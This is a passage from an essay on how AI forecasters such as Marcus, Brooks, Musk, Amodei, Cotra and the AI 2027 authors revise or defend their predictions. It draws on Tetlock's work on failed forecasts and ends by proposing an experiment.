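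Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that neither side had moved substantially towards the other, and two ways of measuring the gap support them. In percentage points, the gap shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned camp lowered its estimate. The concerned camp's odds went from 333 times the risk skeptics' odds to 208 times, which closes only 8 percent of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

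Participants could summarize the other camp's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. They also had little new evidence to react to, since no near-term question resolved during the exchange, and even the most useful one could be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

The exchange uncovered some existing agreement. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The median risk skeptic gave 30 percent and the median concerned participant 40 percent. Much of their dispute over the period to 2100 therefore concerned how soon AI could do such damage, and extinction in particular.

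The panel answered a question about AI's importance, while the two debates were about catastrophe, so comparing them doesn't show that events change minds where arguments fail to. The risk skeptics in the exchange already expected powerful AI by 2100, so they could have raised their forecasts of its importance without becoming more worried.

### Marcus and Brooks

At the start of 2026, Gary Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or the next. He thought that scaling, or improving models by adding computing power and data, had reached diminishing returns. He also predicted that his 2026 forecasts would be less accurate than his 2025 ones, because researchers had become more open to new approaches, which might lead to real progress.

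In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, published in April, Marcus applied that description to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Leaked source code had revealed a component of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, built largely from if–then rules. Marcus concluded that Claude Code was "neurosymbolic", a combination of neural networks and classical rule-based AI. He has recommended that combination for 25 years, and he called the discovery a "massive vindication".

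So he came to think AI could do more, and he also became more confident in his theory. The evidence supports his theory less than he suggests. Almost all commercial software contains if–then rules, and one of his readers pointed out that OpenAI was already using simple text matching to catch bad output from GPT-3. If ordinary code around a language model is enough to make a product neurosymbolic, hardly any successful product could have counted against his theory. A better test would compare what an old model can do inside the new software with what a new model can do inside very simple software.

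By September Marcus had returned to his bet with Miles Brundage. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero". That is compatible with his earlier range of zero to four, but it is odd that his upper limit fell in a year when AI improved so much.

When OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the new system could be a real step towards AGI or could have no use outside mathematics. He complained that OpenAI had revealed neither its method nor how often the system failed. The complaint was fair, since both details would help to decide between the two possibilities.

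After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, Marcus leaned towards a narrow reading of the result. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing". But he argued that it had needed a brilliant mathematician's guidance, along with Lean and its library of two million lines of mathematics, and that other fields have nothing similar. He compared it to the computer Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which didn't lead to much outside chess.

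Marcus also recalled predicting in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. That prediction looks good, and he deserves credit for it. In the same post, he doesn't mention that he had called Eric Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the proof. Zvi quotes him as writing that a week earlier forecasters had still expected it in 2035, and that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test". Marcus more or less agrees, but they differ on what counts as testable. Yudkowsky includes making AI better at making AI, while Marcus doubts that the methods will help much in biology, business or robotics. The same proof could therefore make both of them more confident. Progress on work that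 is hard to check would be a better test of Marcus's theory, and his bet with Brundage includes several such tasks.

Rodney Brooks has also become more complimentary. In January 2026 he asked himself whether he had seen language models coming, and answered "No and yes". In 2018 he had predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published the key paper. Both parts came true, but Brooks admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models, and that he was lucky with the date. He also described "real progress" in coding assistants, which he considered a narrow field. He thought the improvement came from constraining models with other software, not necessarily from more training. Like Marcus, he saw the success of coding agents as support for a view he already held.

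Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, went further in November, when he credited machine learning with "tremendous success after success". He compared it to steam power, which transformed the world repeatedly until around 1900, when it stopped being the best solution to new problems. He wrote that current methods may also reach their limits, but that nobody knows when.

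That position is milder than predicting an early end, and it's hard to disagree with, but it's of little use in a dispute about the next ten years. By his account, steam had a run of about 200 years, so an enthusiast could accept the comparison and still expect AI to transform everything before its own run ends. Because Brooks gave no probabilities, readers can't measure how far his expectations moved, though they can see his tone change.

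### Musk, Amodei and the authors of *AI 2027*

Musk's predicted date has moved later. In 2024 he guessed around the end of 2025, and on 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus considers this the same prediction with a new date, and says Musk didn't respond to a million-dollar bet either time.

The two predictions differ slightly. The newer one excludes physical work, which makes it easier to fulfil, but it requires AI to be superhuman at every digital task, which may be harder than being smarter overall than any one person. If they are close enough to compare, the deadline was pushed back by 24 months in the 29 months between them, or about ten months a year. At that rate, the deadline would arrive around 2034.

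Musk has not said which assumption was wrong, so there is no sign that he has revised his theory. There is also little sign that the press has stopped trusting him. Marcus complains that the technology publication The Information reported Musk's latest predictions without examining his record. But Marcus is a critic who chose that example himself, and he also names two journalists who do challenge technology executives.

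Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. The AI Forecast Ledger marks the 90 percent prediction as missed. In October 2025, Amodei said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. If so, that is impressive and relevant to how soon AI might speed up AI research. But most people who heard the prediction in March would have assumed he meant code in general. By choosing the narrower meaning after the deadline, he avoided saying whether his estimate for everyone else had changed.

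By his own account, Sam Altman of OpenAI has become more optimistic. Marcus's post includes a September 2026 remark in which Altman said that a year earlier he had not expected to be on a short path to superintelligence, but that he now thought it might happen. The evidence would be stronger if he had published a probability in 2025. Like Musk and Amodei, he also gains commercially when people expect a lot from AI.

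Daniel Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors have revised their views in both directions. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's own median date for AGI was 2028. By November he was saying "around 2030", because events were moving more slowly than the scenario. In August 2026 he and his colleagues raised their estimate of the pace of events. They published their reasons and calculations for this later revision, so outsiders can check it.

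Todd, an enthusiast, decided that he had underestimated AI progress. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the slower one before it, but the fast trend continued. He says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected this mistake and his habit of misjudging growth on benchmarks, and that his later forecasts were more accurate. His account comes close to showing that he revised his theory, which would require him to name a mistake and then make different forecasts.

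Revisions that always go the same way are a bad sign, even when each one seems reasonable. A forecast should already include everything the forecaster expects to learn, so nobody should be able to guess the direction of the next change. Someone who has watched Musk's deadline can guess that he will push it back again. The same criticism applies to people who keep raising their forecasts of AI's test scores and find them too low again a few months later. If they expect scores to exceed their forecasts again, they should raise those forecasts now.

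### Three defenses of a failed forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later worked on the 2023 exchange about AI risk, studied how experts react to being wrong. For the research in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked political experts how likely certain events were if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. He could then use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each expert should change their mind. Experts whose predictions failed usually changed their minds much less than their own earlier answers required, and they gave various reasons for this. Three of those reasons are common in arguments about AI, and each is sometimes correct.

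Giving a new date without a new explanation, as Musk has done, amounts to claiming that he was wrong only about the timing, though he hasn't said so explicitly. That defense is sound when the delay is short compared with the disagreement. For example, Aidan McLau's forecast about the Millennium Prize problems was off by less than a year, while the typical researcher's was off by 28 years.

The defense fails when the date was the main point. Hardly anyone disputes that AI might some day be smarter than any human, so Musk's 2025 prediction added little apart from the date. It helps to check whether the predicted wait gets shorter as the years pass. If somebody says "two years" in 2024 and "two years" again in 2026, the predicted date has slipped by the full two years.

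Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need and when somebody could afford it. Its dates now look much too late. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, one participant defends the model, arguing that nearly everything in it was more or less correct except for one badly wrong parameter. That parameter was the speed of algorithmic progress, or how quickly better methods reduce the computing power that AI needs.

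Alternatively, Cotra may have leaned towards later dates whenever she had a choice. She said she had rounded algorithmic progress down. But according to the same participant, the published estimate she started from was so low that rounding it up would still have given dates far too late, which would make her data the main source of error.

The defense that one parameter was wrong is sound if researchers can measure that parameter without using the outcome they are trying to explain. For algorithmic progress, they can check how much computing newer methods need to match an older result, then put the new value into the model and see what it would have predicted. Without an independent measurement, this defense can excuse any failure, because almost any model gives the right answer if someone can adjust one number afterwards. The corrected model should also make new predictions that could fail.

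Brooks's "hemming and hawing" category is an example of the objection that the test was unfair. He applies it to Waymo's taxis and to flying cars. Brooks says that in 2018 a flying car meant a vehicle that could both drive on a road and fly. The term now also covers electric helicopters without wheels.

His objection is strong for the flying cars but weaker for the taxis. Anyone who reads the 2018 prediction would expect a car, so a renamed helicopter doesn't refute it. But passengers can already ride in taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, which was a large part of what people were arguing about in 2018.

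A complaint about a test is most convincing if the person made it before the result. Paul Christiano listed the weaknesses of the olympiad bet years before he lost it, so nobody can accuse him of inventing them to save face. When the complaint comes afterwards, it helps to ask whether the same person would have made it after the opposite result. If AI had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis even with Lean and an expert's help, would Marcus have dismissed the failure because mathematics is a special case? If not, the success should count as some evidence too.

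Tetlock also found that people rarely use these arguments when they were right. Few forecasters say they were nearly wrong or that the test was too easy on them. Brooks did so when he called his 2023 date lucky. Yudkowsky could say the same about the olympiad, where his winning forecast was only 16 percent.

### The record or the new systems?

Some people change their minds about AI without having made a formal prediction. In March 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had spent several weeks on an open problem and then learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. Knuth was delighted and wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". He had not recorded a probability, so it's impossible to say what his opinion was before or how far it has moved.

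The two causes can combine, as they did for Cotra. She recorded her forecasts for 2026 in mid-January, and by early March her forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete was clearly too low. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) explains that she decided to rescore her forecasts five months early because of news that AI was proving dozens of theorems.

She reconsidered because of the news rather than the list. But the list included nine other predictions she could check, some of which AI had not yet fulfilled, and its wording led her to qualify her first verdict on the mathematics paper. Without the list, she might have concluded from the theorems that AI was ahead of her expectations in every area.

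The effect of Caplan's bet on his views can't be separated from the effect of his experience with GPT-4, because he got that experience by grading the exam that tested the bet. Litt also had a bet on record, but as a working mathematician he would have seen the new models' results anyway.

The panel should be more informative, but it can't separate the effect of recording a forecast from the effect of AI news, because everyone on it did the former and lived through the same nine months of the latter. Panelists could also compare their answers with other people's, which might explain some of the superforecasters' move towards the experts. Members of the public recorded forecasts too, and their answers moved by only 0.07, so writing down a forecast isn't enough to change someone's mind. Experts and superforecasters may have moved more because they follow AI more closely or put more effort into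 their answers.

Selection bias makes the evidence harder to interpret. People who agree to record forecasts are probably more willing than most to change their minds. Those who do change their minds are also more likely to write about it, as Todd and Caplan did, than people who dismiss a failed prediction.

An experiment could separate the effect of reviewing past forecasts from the effect of using new AI systems. The organizers of a panel could show half the members their old forecasts next to the results and leave the other half to rely on memory. They could also choose half of each group at random to spend several hours using the newest systems on their own work. Everyone would then answer the same long-term question again.

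Detecting an effect of the reminder would take a fairly large panel. Since 74 percent of LEAP participants stayed within one point, the standard deviation of individual changes was probably about 0.9 points. The organizers would need roughly 300 people with the reminder and 300 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 points, which is as large as the experts' whole change over nine months. Only 264 experts and superforecasters answered LEAP's question twice.
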